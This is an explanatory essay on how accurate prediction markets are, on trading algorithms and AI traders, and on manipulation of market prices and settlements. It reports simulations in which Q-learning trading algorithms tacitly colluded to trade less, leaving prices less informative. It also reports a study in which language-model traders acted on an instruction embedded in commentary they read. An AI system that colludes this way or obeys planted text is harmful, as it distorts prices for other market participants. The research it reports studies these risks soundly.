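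Overall, events that prediction markets gave a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the abstract quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). The forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, when much of the relevant information was still missing (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос*, 2026). Calibration was worse in some of the areas where people are most likely to act on the forecasts. The markets overestimated the chances of events in military conflicts, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of election-related events.

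A few large misses don't show that a market is badly calibrated. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) lists several from Polymarket. A week before the 2024 US election, a contract on Kamala Harris winning the popular vote cost 73 cents, and she lost it. A contract on Ali Khamenei no longer being Iran's leader by February 28 cost 2 cents a week before it paid out. If 2-cent prices are well calibrated, about one in fifty such events should happen.

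Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, looked for errors that depend on the subject and the time left, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le's method estimates a number b for each kind of contract. If there is no general tilt towards yes or no, then:

real odds = (odds implied by the price)ᵇ

When b is 1, the prices are calibrated. When b is above 1, they are too close to 50%, so favourites are too cheap and long shots too dear. When b is below 1, they are too extreme. These are some of the values for Kalshi:

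| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours before | 2 days to a week before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sport | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. For a political contract about a week before the result, the real odds are about 2.33^1.83 = 4.7, a probability of about 83%. For a weather contract in its last hour, the same price corresponds to a probability of only about 64%. Political prices are also compressed toward 50% on Polymarket, where the exponent b averages 1.45. Individual values of b are less certain, because roughly half the variation between them is estimation noise.

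Le doesn't establish why political prices are compressed. One possible reason is that traders hold different pieces of evidence. If two people start at 50% and each independently finds evidence that justifies 70% (odds of 2.33 to 1), the combined evidence justifies odds of 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4 to 1, or about 84%. But their mean belief is still 70%. A price near that mean would therefore be too close to 50% unless the traders also learned from each other.

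Large trades weren't better calibrated either. In models like Kyle's, larger trades can carry private information and should improve calibration. But for political contracts on Kalshi, b was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, so prices were more compressed in larger trades. The evidence for this on Polymarket was weaker. At least here, larger trades don't seem to have reflected better knowledge.

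Prices can have these errors and still be well calibrated overall, because opposite errors can cancel out. If a third of 70-cent contracts had an 83% chance of paying out and the rest had a 64% chance, about 70% of the whole group would pay out.

The two studies also found different patterns, so it is unclear how to correct an election price. Dickerson and colleagues found that election events happened more often than forecast, which would support raising a 20-cent price, but Le's finding that political long shots were overpriced would support lowering it.

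### Calibration and information

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without providing any information about which outcome will happen. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) gives the example of sports without draws, where a forecaster who gives every team a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated because exactly one of the two teams wins each game.

The Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecasts and the outcomes (coded 0 or 1), takes this into account. It splits into three parts:

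Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error and resolution are calculated by grouping forecasts with the same stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share of events that happened, so it measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus itself. It depends only on the events, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts them.

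Four forecasters estimate the home team's chance of winning each of the same 200 games. The home team wins 100 of them, so the uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Forecasts | Home wins in each group | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every game | 100 of 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% for half, 20% for half | 80 of 100, 20 of 100 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 60% for half, 40% for half | 80 of 100, 20 of 100 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
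| 100% for half, 0% for half | 99 of 100, 1 of 100 | 0.0001 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The third forecaster is slightly worse calibrated than the first but far more useful. It separates the games as well as the second does and is just too cautious. Anyone who knew its record could correct the error by reading "60%" as 80%, but no such correction could help the first forecaster.

Compression in political prices can be corrected, at least if the pattern is stable. Resolution, the ability to tell which events will happen, has to come from information. In the *PNAS* study, forecasts became more accurate as events approached, mainly because resolution improved, not calibration.

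Some measures of accuracy don't separate skill from the difficulty of the question. Mancino and colleagues examined 679 of Polymarket's largest markets and counted a market as "well-calibrated" if its price a week ahead was within 25 percentage points of the outcome, where yes is 100% and no is 0%. These markets accounted for 68.2% of the money traded. But a contract on a fair coin toss, correctly priced at 50 cents, would always fail this test. The contract on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election failed it at 67 cents, although 67% may well have been a sensible estimate.

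### What markets add to other forecasts

A market is most useful when it improves on the forecasts people would otherwise have used. Decker found that markets did consistently better than the other forecasts Decker examined, except for sports betting odds, which are themselves market prices. Markets also beat ViEWS, Uppsala University's system for forecasting combat deaths, on geopolitics. But Decker doesn't know which forecasts people would have relied on without the markets, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

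Whether market prices forecast elections better than opinion polls depends on how the polls are interpreted. In 2008, Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared 964 polls from five US presidential elections with prices on a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa. The prices were closer to the result 74% of the time. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien objected that a poll measures opinion on the day, and that early leads tend to shrink before the election. Once they adjusted for this, the polls forecast better than the prices.

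Kalshi's prediction market forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions about as accurately as a survey of the banks that deal directly with the Fed, according to Fortune (2026). Market prices also respond to news at once, while the survey appears every six weeks. However, much of Kalshi's advantage in accuracy over other forecasters came from a single meeting in September 2024, when it gave a higher probability to the half-point cut that followed, and one meeting is very little evidence of a lasting advantage.

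Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) found in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* that markets forecast infectious disease less accurately than simple baselines. They note that traders are self-selected and typically know little epidemiology, though markets can respond quickly to news. Early reactions may also be too strong. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reports that after a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket's price for the World Health Organization declaring a hantavirus pandemic that year was 19 cents. It later fell to 5 cents. The drop doesn't prove that 19 cents was too high at the time, because traders had learned more by then.

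Some of a market's accuracy seems to come from choosing good forecasters, which other methods can also do. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly and earn scores for accuracy, and a program combines their answers. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2016) compared a prediction market with team prediction polls and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Under both systems, small groups of forecasters with excellent records did better than larger crowds.

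Real money may not be necessary for accuracy either. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) cites an experiment from more than twenty years ago in which a play-money market was as accurate as a real-money one. Servan-Schreiber makes a living from prediction markets and also wrote *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (2026), so is not a neutral source. But the *PNAS* study found good calibration across platforms that included Manifold and Metaculus, where nobody has to stake money. A public record of who was right may be enough incentive for many people.

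Adding money to a market doesn't necessarily make its prices more accurate. Comparing the most popular markets with others can't isolate the effect of money, because popular markets often concern the most interesting questions, which may be harder or easier to predict. Decker avoided this problem by using traders' luck. People who win a bet on Polymarket spend much of the winnings on the kinds of markets they already trade. If an election bet happens to enrich people who also bet on the weather, weather markets receive extra money for reasons unrelated to the weather. In the short run, this extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy.

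Kyle's model would predict something similar, since extra trading by people without new information doesn't change how informative the price is. Larger markets may still become more accurate over time by making research more profitable, and Decker thinks this is probable.

AI systems are now a serious alternative to markets. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the news, compares several forecasts of the same event and corrects for known biases. The system matched expert human forecasters on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions. On questions from heavily traded prediction markets, it was less accurate than the price, but combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than the price alone. This suggests that each contained information that the other lacked.

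AI forecasters have improved since then. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus forecasting tournament. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November they equalled or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, and that general-purpose models were only about six months behind specialised systems.

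There is mostly anecdotal evidence that AI systems can beat market prices, rather than just match the best human forecasters. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the founder of one start-up says that its AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Founders whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it. If such systems do forecast more accurately than the market, their trades will move the price towards their forecasts, and their advantage will shrink.

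## What do trading systems learn from prices and profit?

Prices can play three roles in training an automated trading system. Past prices are an input, which the system uses as evidence about what might happen next. The next return, meaning the percentage change in price over the following day or week, is a label, the answer the system learns to predict. Profit after costs is a reward, a score the system learns to raise.

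Profit may be the whole aim of the firm that runs the trading system. It is a proxy only if the target is the asset's actual worth.

### Predicting returns and learning from profit

The simpler approach is supervised learning, in which a model learns from past examples with known answers:

1. For each share and each past day, engineers record what traders knew by then, such as recent returns and the company's latest results.
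2. They attach the label, which is the share's return over the next day.
3. They fit a model that makes the average squared gap between its predictions and the labels as small as possible.
4. Each morning, the system buys the shares with the highest predicted returns and bets against those with the lowest.

Learning from prices has an advantage over learning from clicks. A recommender gets feedback only on the items it shows, but a trading system gets a label for every share every day, whether or not it bought the share.

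Accurate predictions don't guarantee a profit. A model that is right 60% of the time about shares that move by 0.1% gains an average of 0.02% per trade before costs, so it loses money if each trade costs 0.05%. A model that is right only 52% of the time about shares that move by 2% gains 0.08%, which covers the cost.

Reinforcement learning uses profit directly. The system observes its situation, places an order, receives a profit or loss and updates its estimate of how good that order is in that situation. Mostly it chooses the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tries one at random. In Q-learning, a standard method, the update is:

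new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

α is the weight on the latest experience and ρ is the weight on future profit. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.95, an old estimate of £50, a profit of £20 and a best next estimate of £40 give a new estimate of 0.9 × £50 + 0.1 × (£20 + 0.95 × £40) = £50.80. The reward can include trading costs and the system's own effect on the price, but the system learns only about orders it places.

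### Next week's price and the asset's worth

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A reader who wants to win ignores their own taste and picks the faces they expect others to pick, knowing that the others are doing the same.

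A trading system that sells next week faces a similar problem. Suppose a share costs £100 today and will pay out £110 or £90 in a year, depending on how the company does. Careful research reveals which it will be. A popular columnist, whose views have nothing to do with the company's prospects, moves next week's price up or down by £6. The research moves it by only £1, because few people have done it.

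| Research | Columnist | Price next week | Payout in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Praises the share | £107 | £110 |
| Good | Criticises it | £95 | £110 |
| Bad | Praises it | £105 | £90 |
| Bad | Criticises it | £93 | £90 |

Suppose the four cases are equally likely, and a system can bet on a rise or a fall. If it closes its bets after a week, following the columnist earns £6 a share on average and following the research earns £1. If it waits for the payout, following the columnist earns nothing and following the research earns £10. The one-week system therefore learns to favour the columnist over the research, and a system that waits learns the opposite. The one-week system is right that the columnist moves the price, but it has learned nothing from this about the company.

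*Herd on the Street* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1992) models how traders' time horizons affect what information they choose to study. Traders who can hold an asset indefinitely want information that others lack, because the price doesn't yet reflect it. But those who must sell soon profit only if others act on the same information before they sell, so they may benefit from studying what others are studying. In some of the model's possible outcomes, traders herd on information that has nothing to do with the asset's worth.

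Short horizons don't always mislead. If the company in the example published its results next week, the research would pay off soon. Engineers also have a good reason to use short horizons, because ten years of prices contain about 520 separate one-week returns for each share but only ten one-year returns. They often have to choose between many labels that reflect other traders' behaviour and a few that are closer to what the company is worth.

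### Losses, noise and overfitting

A trading firm with a bad model loses money until it changes the model or goes broke, whereas a search engine can rank a poor page first and lose almost no revenue. Trading losses remove bad models, but they can also remove good ones that were unlucky.

Luck is hard to rule out because returns are noisy. If a strategy beat the market by an average of 5% a year, with a standard deviation of 15%, it would take 36 years for that average to reach two standard errors. By comparison, a busy website could detect a three-percentage-point gap in click rates within hours.

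Extra trades add less evidence than they seem to when their results are correlated. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily calls to buy or sell 24 large US-listed shares from three language models (Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek). Claude's 930 completed calls gained 1.83% on average over about a month, with a standard deviation of 17.5%. If the calls were independent, the standard error would be 0.6 points and the gain would look statistically reliable. But the calls came from only 160 dates, or about eight separate months, and most of the shares were in technology and tended to move together. With only eight independent observations, the standard error would be 6.2 points. The true standard error is somewhere between these two figures.

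Noise also makes it easy to find strategies that worked only by chance. Before risking money, firms usually run a backtest, which calculates what a strategy would have earned on past prices. Suppose they try many worthless strategies on ten years of data, again with a standard deviation of 15% a year:

| Worthless strategies tried | Typical apparent gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% a year |
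| 10 | 7% a year |
| 100 | 12% a year |
| 1,000 | 15% a year |

This is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its data. It is also the regressional form of Goodhart's law, since choosing the highest score selects for luck. Testing the chosen model on fresh data exposes the problem, but only if the firm doesn't keep reusing that data until a model passes.

Good trading results can be hard to judge. One of Zhang's own policies, which combined the models' calls, earned 51% a year more on its invested money than its exposure to the market would explain. But this excess return was only two standard errors above zero, most of it came from two shares, and Zhang had developed the policy's rules on the same data.

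Backtests of a language model can also mislead because its training data may describe what happened next. Zhang's live calls mostly avoid this problem. Zhang also cites research in which the reported advantages of language models shrank when researchers tested them over longer periods and on more shares, and accounted for failed companies and the number of strategies tried.

A backtest also usually assumes that the strategy would not have changed the prices it traded at. In the earlier example of Kyle's model, an insider who bought 2,000 shares pushed the price up to £110 on average, which was what each share was worth, and so made no profit. A backtest that priced those shares at £100 would have shown a profit of £20,000.

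Patterns also fade as more people trade on them. If a share reliably rose on Mondays, traders would buy it on Fridays, and the rise would move to Friday. Trading systems can therefore make a profitable pattern disappear by learning it, whereas a web page does not become less relevant when a search engine learns that it is relevant.

### Algorithms that learned to hold back

When traders compete to profit from what they know, prices normally come to reflect that knowledge. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that learning algorithms may compete less than expected.

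Their simulated market extends Kyle's model. In each period, two Q-learning algorithms see exactly what a new asset is worth, along with the previous asset's worth and price, and choose among 15 order sizes. They can't communicate. Other participants either trade at random or buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above. A market maker sets the price.

To see why two traders would be tempted to collude, suppose the asset is worth £12 more than usual and each share either of them orders raises the price by 1p.

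| | Orders | Price rise | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 and 400 | £8 | £1,600 each |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 300 and 300 | £6 | £1,800 each |
| One holds back and the other exploits it | 300 and 450 | £7.50 | £1,350 and £2,025 |

Both traders gain if they hold back, but each could gain more by exploiting the other, so a single round of trading should end in competition. In the simulations, the algorithms held back anyway, for reasons that differed between markets.

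When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, the algorithms learned to retaliate. They placed modest orders after a moderate price move and aggressive orders after a large one, which was a sign that someone had ordered too much. Early in training, aggressive orders did well against rivals acting at random. Once both algorithms traded aggressively, profits fell, and so did their estimates of what aggressive orders would earn. Modest orders after a moderate price move then began to look better. When both algorithms placed them, the price again moved only moderately, which led both to keep placing modest orders.

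The researchers tested this explanation by forcing one algorithm to trade aggressively for a single period. It gained at first, but in the next period both algorithms traded aggressively and lost money. When the researchers hid the previous price from the algorithms, the extra profits disappeared. With the price visible, the algorithms earned about three-quarters of the extra profit available to a cartel, or roughly 10% more than under competition.

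When random trading was heavy, or few investors ignored news, the algorithms could learn too little from prices for retaliation to work. They still held back, but because of a learning error. Suppose a large order earns £10 on average and a small one £8. If unlucky losses cut the estimate for the large order to £5, the algorithm switches to small orders and rarely tries the large one again. If lucky gains raise the estimate to £15, the algorithm keeps placing large orders until the estimate falls back to £10. Only underestimates persist, and they affect large orders most because random price moves change the profit on those orders more. A recommender makes the same error when it stops showing a good item after a poor start.

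In both kinds of market, more collusion made prices less informative and mispricing larger, so algorithms can earn more while making prices less accurate. The paper measures informativeness by comparing the variance of informed orders with that of random ones. In the example above, traders who earned three-quarters of the cartel's extra profit would order a total of 700 shares instead of 800. The price would rise by £7 instead of £8, and informativeness on this measure would fall by about 23%.

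The study builds on *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which pricing algorithms for competing sellers learned to keep prices high by retaliating against price cuts. The simulated market in the 2020 paper had no private information or random trading.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the Wharton paper says there was none. This is a fair point about the word and may matter in court, but the prices are less informative whatever the behaviour is called.

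The lack of realism is a more serious problem. The algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, in a market whose basic conditions never changed. Dou and colleagues reply that firms often train trading algorithms in simulators before using them. But a firm's simulator doesn't contain its rivals' real algorithms, so cooperation learned there might not last when the firm trades against them. Collusion also weakened as the number of informed traders grew from two to nine. The kind that depends on a learning error seems especially fragile, because a rival that learned properly could trade more without retaliation. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and do not estimate how common such collusion is in real markets.

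### Do AI traders crowd into the same trades?

Most language models that trade have not learned from trading profits. Developers give them prices and news as input and ask what to buy. The models may still trade alike because they have similar training or receive the same information.

In Zhang's data, when all three models gave a recommendation on the same share, all three recommendations were "buy" 97% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, so by a standard formula the three were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03 independent voters. The correlation is high partly because the models rarely output "sell", and models that all output "buy" are right or wrong together. Zhang also left out "hold" answers, which may have hidden some disagreement.

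Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven models to trade in 64 invented scenarios. They removed the part of each model's response that the gap between price and worth explained, and measured how similar the rest was. More capable models were more alike, and having the same developer made no significant difference. If the average correlation between N traders' errors is r and each error has variance σ², the variance of their average error is:

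(1 − r) × σ²/N + r × σ²

Adding traders shrinks only the first term. For these models, the second term was about half the variance of a single model's error, so about half of that variance would remain even with a very large group. The link with capability is less certain, because the 21 pairs compared came from only seven models.

Traders that act alike can make prices more accurate. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, replacing random traders with language models brought the price closer to the asset's value when the models had accurate information. When every model read commentary claiming that the estimate of this value was 25–30% too high, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market with only random traders. But the commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, so the result partly measures how readily the models follow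 instructions in the text they read.

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe a three-week trading event that their company ran. Users put real money into 3,505 accounts, all run by the same language model, to trade 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that people buy mainly to speculate. On one day, 1,544 accounts bought the same coin within an hour. The average overlap between two accounts' holdings rose from 30% to 47% over the event, and the median account lost about half its money.

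The company also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. This is weak evidence of crowding, because the accounts made about 100 trades every ten minutes on average. Some crowding was also likely from the start, because the accounts used one model and traded 12 coins.

The display can also cause crowding, as it did among a later group of the company's AI traders, which mostly used simulated money. The traders saw a list of the three assets that had risen most, and chose the third about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. Search users' clicks similarly depend on what the results page shows. The traders lost money overall, even though the simulation left out any effect of their trades on prices.

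Crowding can also cancel the advantage of a better model. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had 11 AI players repeatedly choose between two sides, with the less popular side winning. A single player using a stronger model had a small, uncertain advantage. The advantage disappeared with two or three such players, and with six, the stronger models did worse than the weaker ones. This was a small pilot, and real markets don't always reward being in the minority. A trader who buys before the crowd can profit when the crowd follows, as in Keynes's competition.

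By contrast, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading research, reports that language models in US Federal Reserve experiments herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. This is compatible with the other results, because herding in those experiments meant copying others, and models that ignore each other can still make the same trade for the same reasons. The survey found no study that applied standard measures of herding to live AI trading. Zhang cites research on real markets in which orders for shares in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. That would be expected if many investors were consulting the same models, though it doesn't show that they were.

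## When does a market price stop tracking the truth?

Anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by trading against it, and those trades push the price towards the right one. But traders who know the truth may lack the money to correct the price, or may earn more by going along with the mistake. A price can also accurately measure something other than what its readers think it measures.

### Right, but out of money

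Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives an example in which two contracts to deliver the same German government bonds on the same date cost 240,000 Deutschmarks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt makes 5,000 Deutschmarks by the delivery date, because the two prices have to meet by then.

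The exchanges require deposits of DM6,500 in all, and traders must cover losses as soon as prices move. If the Frankfurt price rises to DM250,000 while the London price doesn't change, the arbitrageur has to pay DM5,000 immediately. Someone who started with DM9,000 has only DM2,500 left after the deposits, so they have to close the trade at a loss even though they were right about the prices. To close it, they have to buy in Frankfurt, which pushes the price there higher.

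Most arbitrageurs trade with other people's money, which makes this worse. Their clients rarely understand the trades, so they judge an arbitrageur by past returns and withdraw money after a loss. Shleifer and Vishny model this with an asset that, scaled up, is worth £100 million. Pessimistic traders are willing to put only £70 million into it. Specialists who know its real worth put in all the £20 million they manage, so the price is £90 million. Then the pessimists become gloomier:

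| | Pessimists' money | Specialists' money | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | £70m | £20m | £90m |
| Later, if specialists could replace their losses | £60m | £20m | £80m |
| Later, with losses and withdrawals | £60m | £16.4m | £76.4m |

In the last row, the specialists have lost £3 million on their holding, and their clients have withdrawn another £0.6 million. The specialists' share of the asset has fallen from 22.2% to 21.4%, so they sold some of it when it was cheapest. The clients use returns as a proxy for skill, and here that proxy is most misleading when the opportunity is best.

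The specialists still make money on average and usually move prices in the right direction. Some funds restrict withdrawals, and outside investors with spare money could also trade against mispricing. Shleifer and Vishny expect both to help correct moderate errors, but they think that after a very large error, most specialists will have nothing left to invest and outsiders won't know the market well enough to replace them.

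A Polymarket trader pays the full price of a contract upfront, so nobody can demand more cash later, but the money stays tied up until the contract settles. If an event is certain to happen in a year and the contract costs 95 cents, buying it earns about 5%. Anyone who can earn 5% elsewhere has no reason to correct the price.

### Buying to resell

A price can be far too high even when everyone has been told what the asset is worth. Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, ran laboratory markets for a share that paid a random dividend after each of 15 periods and had no other value. With an average dividend of 24 cents, for example, the share was worth $3.60 before the first period and 24 cents before the last. The experimenters announced this value before every period, and nobody had private information. Even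 so, 14 of the 22 experiments produced a bubble.

One explanation is that traders bought to resell. Suppose six dividends remain, so the share is worth $1.44. A trader who buys it for $2, collects a dividend and resells it for $2 makes 24 cents on average. The purchase makes sense as long as someone else will pay $2, but whoever holds the share when buyers run out loses money.

Price movements fit this explanation. When traders made as many bids to buy as offers to sell, the price tended to fall in the next period by the average dividend, as it should have. When bids outnumbered offers, the price fell by less or rose. A trading system with a short horizon could therefore have profited by learning to follow the bids without learning anything about the share's worth, just as the system in the earlier example profited by following a columnist.

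Bubbles became less common as the traders gained experience. Michael Kirchler and Jürgen Huber argued in 2012 that many of the traders were confused by a share whose value keeps falling. Bubbles disappeared when the value stayed constant, or when the experimenters compared the share to a gold mine that was running out. If they are right, experience may have helped mainly by teaching traders what they were trading. The original experiments are therefore good evidence that announcing an asset's value doesn't guarantee a correct price, but weaker evidence that traders who fully understand the value will still produce a bubble.

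### When someone wants the price to be wrong

A politician might bet on their own victory to look like the favourite. If other traders quickly reverse the effect, the politician has wasted the money. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on Manifold, where winnings could go to charity at the time but not to the trader. They chose 817 markets and at random either bet on "yes" until the price rose by five percentage points, bet on "no" until it fell by five, or did nothing. They then measured the average gap between the markets they had pushed up and those they had pushed down:

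| Time after the bets | Gap | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

After two months, a typical market was still nearly three points away from where it would have been. Because the researchers chose the direction at random, real news can't explain the difference.

In their model, the price may return slowly for two reasons. Traders are cautious and have limited money, so they stop betting before fully correcting the price. In a simulation with 11 traders of widely differing opinions, the price recovered only about 40% of a five-point push. Traders may also treat the new price as evidence and revise their estimates. If they adopt the price as their own belief, nobody has a reason to trade against it and the push is permanent.

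Markets with more traders recovered faster. Those with at least the median number of traders closed 33% of the gap in a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets on questions that also appeared on Metaculus closed 47%, compared with 23% for the others, perhaps because an outside estimate made traders rely less on the price. Few of the markets had a Metaculus counterpart, though, so that difference could be due to chance.

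These markets were very small, with 27 traders each on average, and the researchers excluded any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. A second experiment used 110 markets with a currency that traders could exchange for dollars, and its bets averaged about $16. Prices again returned only part of the way in the six days with complete data. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a push of the same size might last even longer in a very large market, because it would cost more to reverse and look more like an informed trade. Nobody has tested this, and large markets also attract more people who look for mistakes.

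A manipulator may succeed without keeping a price distorted for months if a newspaper quotes the price first. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, compared 173.7 million trades with news articles from 2024 and 2025. They found 44,976 price moves of at least five points that came with a burst of one-sided trading. In the days after such a move, articles cited the market's odds about a third more often than in that market's ordinary weeks. A real event could have caused the trading, the price change and the coverage, so this doesn't show that anyone manipulated the prices or that the moves caused the citations.

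Articles quoted the odds within a week of only about 1.4% of the moves. The size of the move mattered much less than how heavily people already traded the market:

| | Least prominent fifth of markets | Most prominent fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Typical net trading behind a five-point move | $5,171 | $56,927 |
| Moves cited within a week | 0.55% | 6.93% |
| Moves per cited move | 182 | 14 |
| Net trading per cited move | $0.9 million | $0.8 million |

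Moving the price in an obscure market costs little, but journalists rarely quote those prices, so it isn't a cheap way to get into the news. The last row doesn't exactly measure the cost of getting a manipulated price cited, partly because the manipulator gets contracts for the money and can sell them later. Still, it suggests that the manipulators to worry about are those with large budgets, such as political campaigns and governments, and that they would probably choose prominent markets.

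### Can manipulators make prices better?

Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can make a market price more accurate. A manipulator trades at bad prices, which gives informed traders more to gain, so more people do research. In the earlier example of Kyle's model, an insider earned £5,000 on average, so research that cost £6,000 was not worth doing. Suppose a manipulator joins, and the other traders know this but can't tell whether the manipulator wants a high price or a low one. If the standard deviation of uninformed orders rises from 1,000 shares to 1,300, the insider's average profit rises to £6,500. Someone will then do the research, and the price will reflect half of the private information instead of none.

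The argument only works if the other traders know that someone may be manipulating the price. If the market makers in the example don't suspect that a manipulator is buying 800 shares, they will set the price £4 too high on average. There must also be informed traders with enough money and time to respond before the contract settles or anyone acts on the price.

In laboratory markets that Hanson, Oprea and David Porter ran in 2006, the other traders expected manipulators and discounted their orders, and prices stayed as accurate as before. The Manifold markets had few traders, most of whom had little to gain from correcting a price, and they corrected prices slowly and incompletely. A heavily traded election market probably responds to manipulation more like the laboratory markets did, at least when its traders suspect manipulation.

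### Moving the result instead of the forecast

Informed traders can't correct a contract's price if a manipulator changes the outcome it pays on. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high after five minutes as it was at the start. The contract originally settled on Bitcoin's price at a single instant, calculated from several exchanges. A trader who held the contract could buy enough Bitcoin in the last few seconds to raise the price to its starting level and collect the $1.

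Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for signs of manipulation on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds grew by about 50%. It grew most when the contract was close to even odds, where a small push could decide the result. In those cases, about a quarter of the late price change reversed within ten seconds, whereas a change caused by real news would normally last.

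The researchers then examined the tenth of five-minute periods with the largest late imbalances. In some of these, traders had given one side at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the end, and the late orders pushed the other way. The favourite lost in 34% of those cases, compared with 1% in ordinary periods. Over two months, 821 accounts roughly broke even in the other periods but made $8.2 million in the periods with large imbalances, where ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

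This doesn't prove intent. A large late order moves the price whatever its purpose, and the researchers selected the 821 accounts partly because they had profited in these periods. A change in Polymarket's rules is better evidence. On July 30, 2026, after press coverage of an early version of the study, Polymarket announced that it would settle these contracts on an average price. Since August 14 it has averaged over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds has a sixth of its former effect.

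| | 79 days before the change | 79 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Strong favourites that lost when late orders pushed against them | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| Strong favourites that lost in ordinary periods | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit of 921 suspected accounts in periods with large imbalances | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

Profits would likely have fallen somewhat anyway, because the researchers had selected accounts that did well before the change. But selecting past winners can't explain why the late pushes also stopped deciding results.

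A longer contract also helps. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract originally settled on a single price too, but the late imbalance grew by only about 7%, with no detectable reversal. Over fifteen minutes, Bitcoin's price has more time to move well away from the starting level, so a small push at the end is less likely to change the outcome.

Some contracts settle on a published report, and the easiest way to change the result may be to pressure its writer. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) describes a Polymarket contract on the dates of Iranian strikes on Israel, on which traders had bet more than $14 million. Intercepted missiles didn't count. Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, reported that a missile warhead had hit open ground outside Jerusalem on March 10, and people who stood to lose money threatened to kill Fabian unless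 the story changed. Fabian did not change it. If such a threat succeeded, the contract could pay out on a false report, and a price that correctly forecast the payout would be wrong about the missile.

### Whether and when

Even a contract that settles honestly may answer a narrower question than its readers realise. A week before the United States struck Iran on February 28, 2026, a Polymarket contract on a strike by that date cost 20 cents. This looks like a sign that traders thought a strike unlikely, but contracts with later deadlines gave a different picture:

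| Deadline | Price | Implied chance of a first strike after the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 | 20 cents | 20% |
| March 31 | 63 cents | 43% |
| December 31 | 75 cents | 12% |

Traders thought a strike that year was likely, but they gave it only about a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) of coming by the end of February if it came at all.

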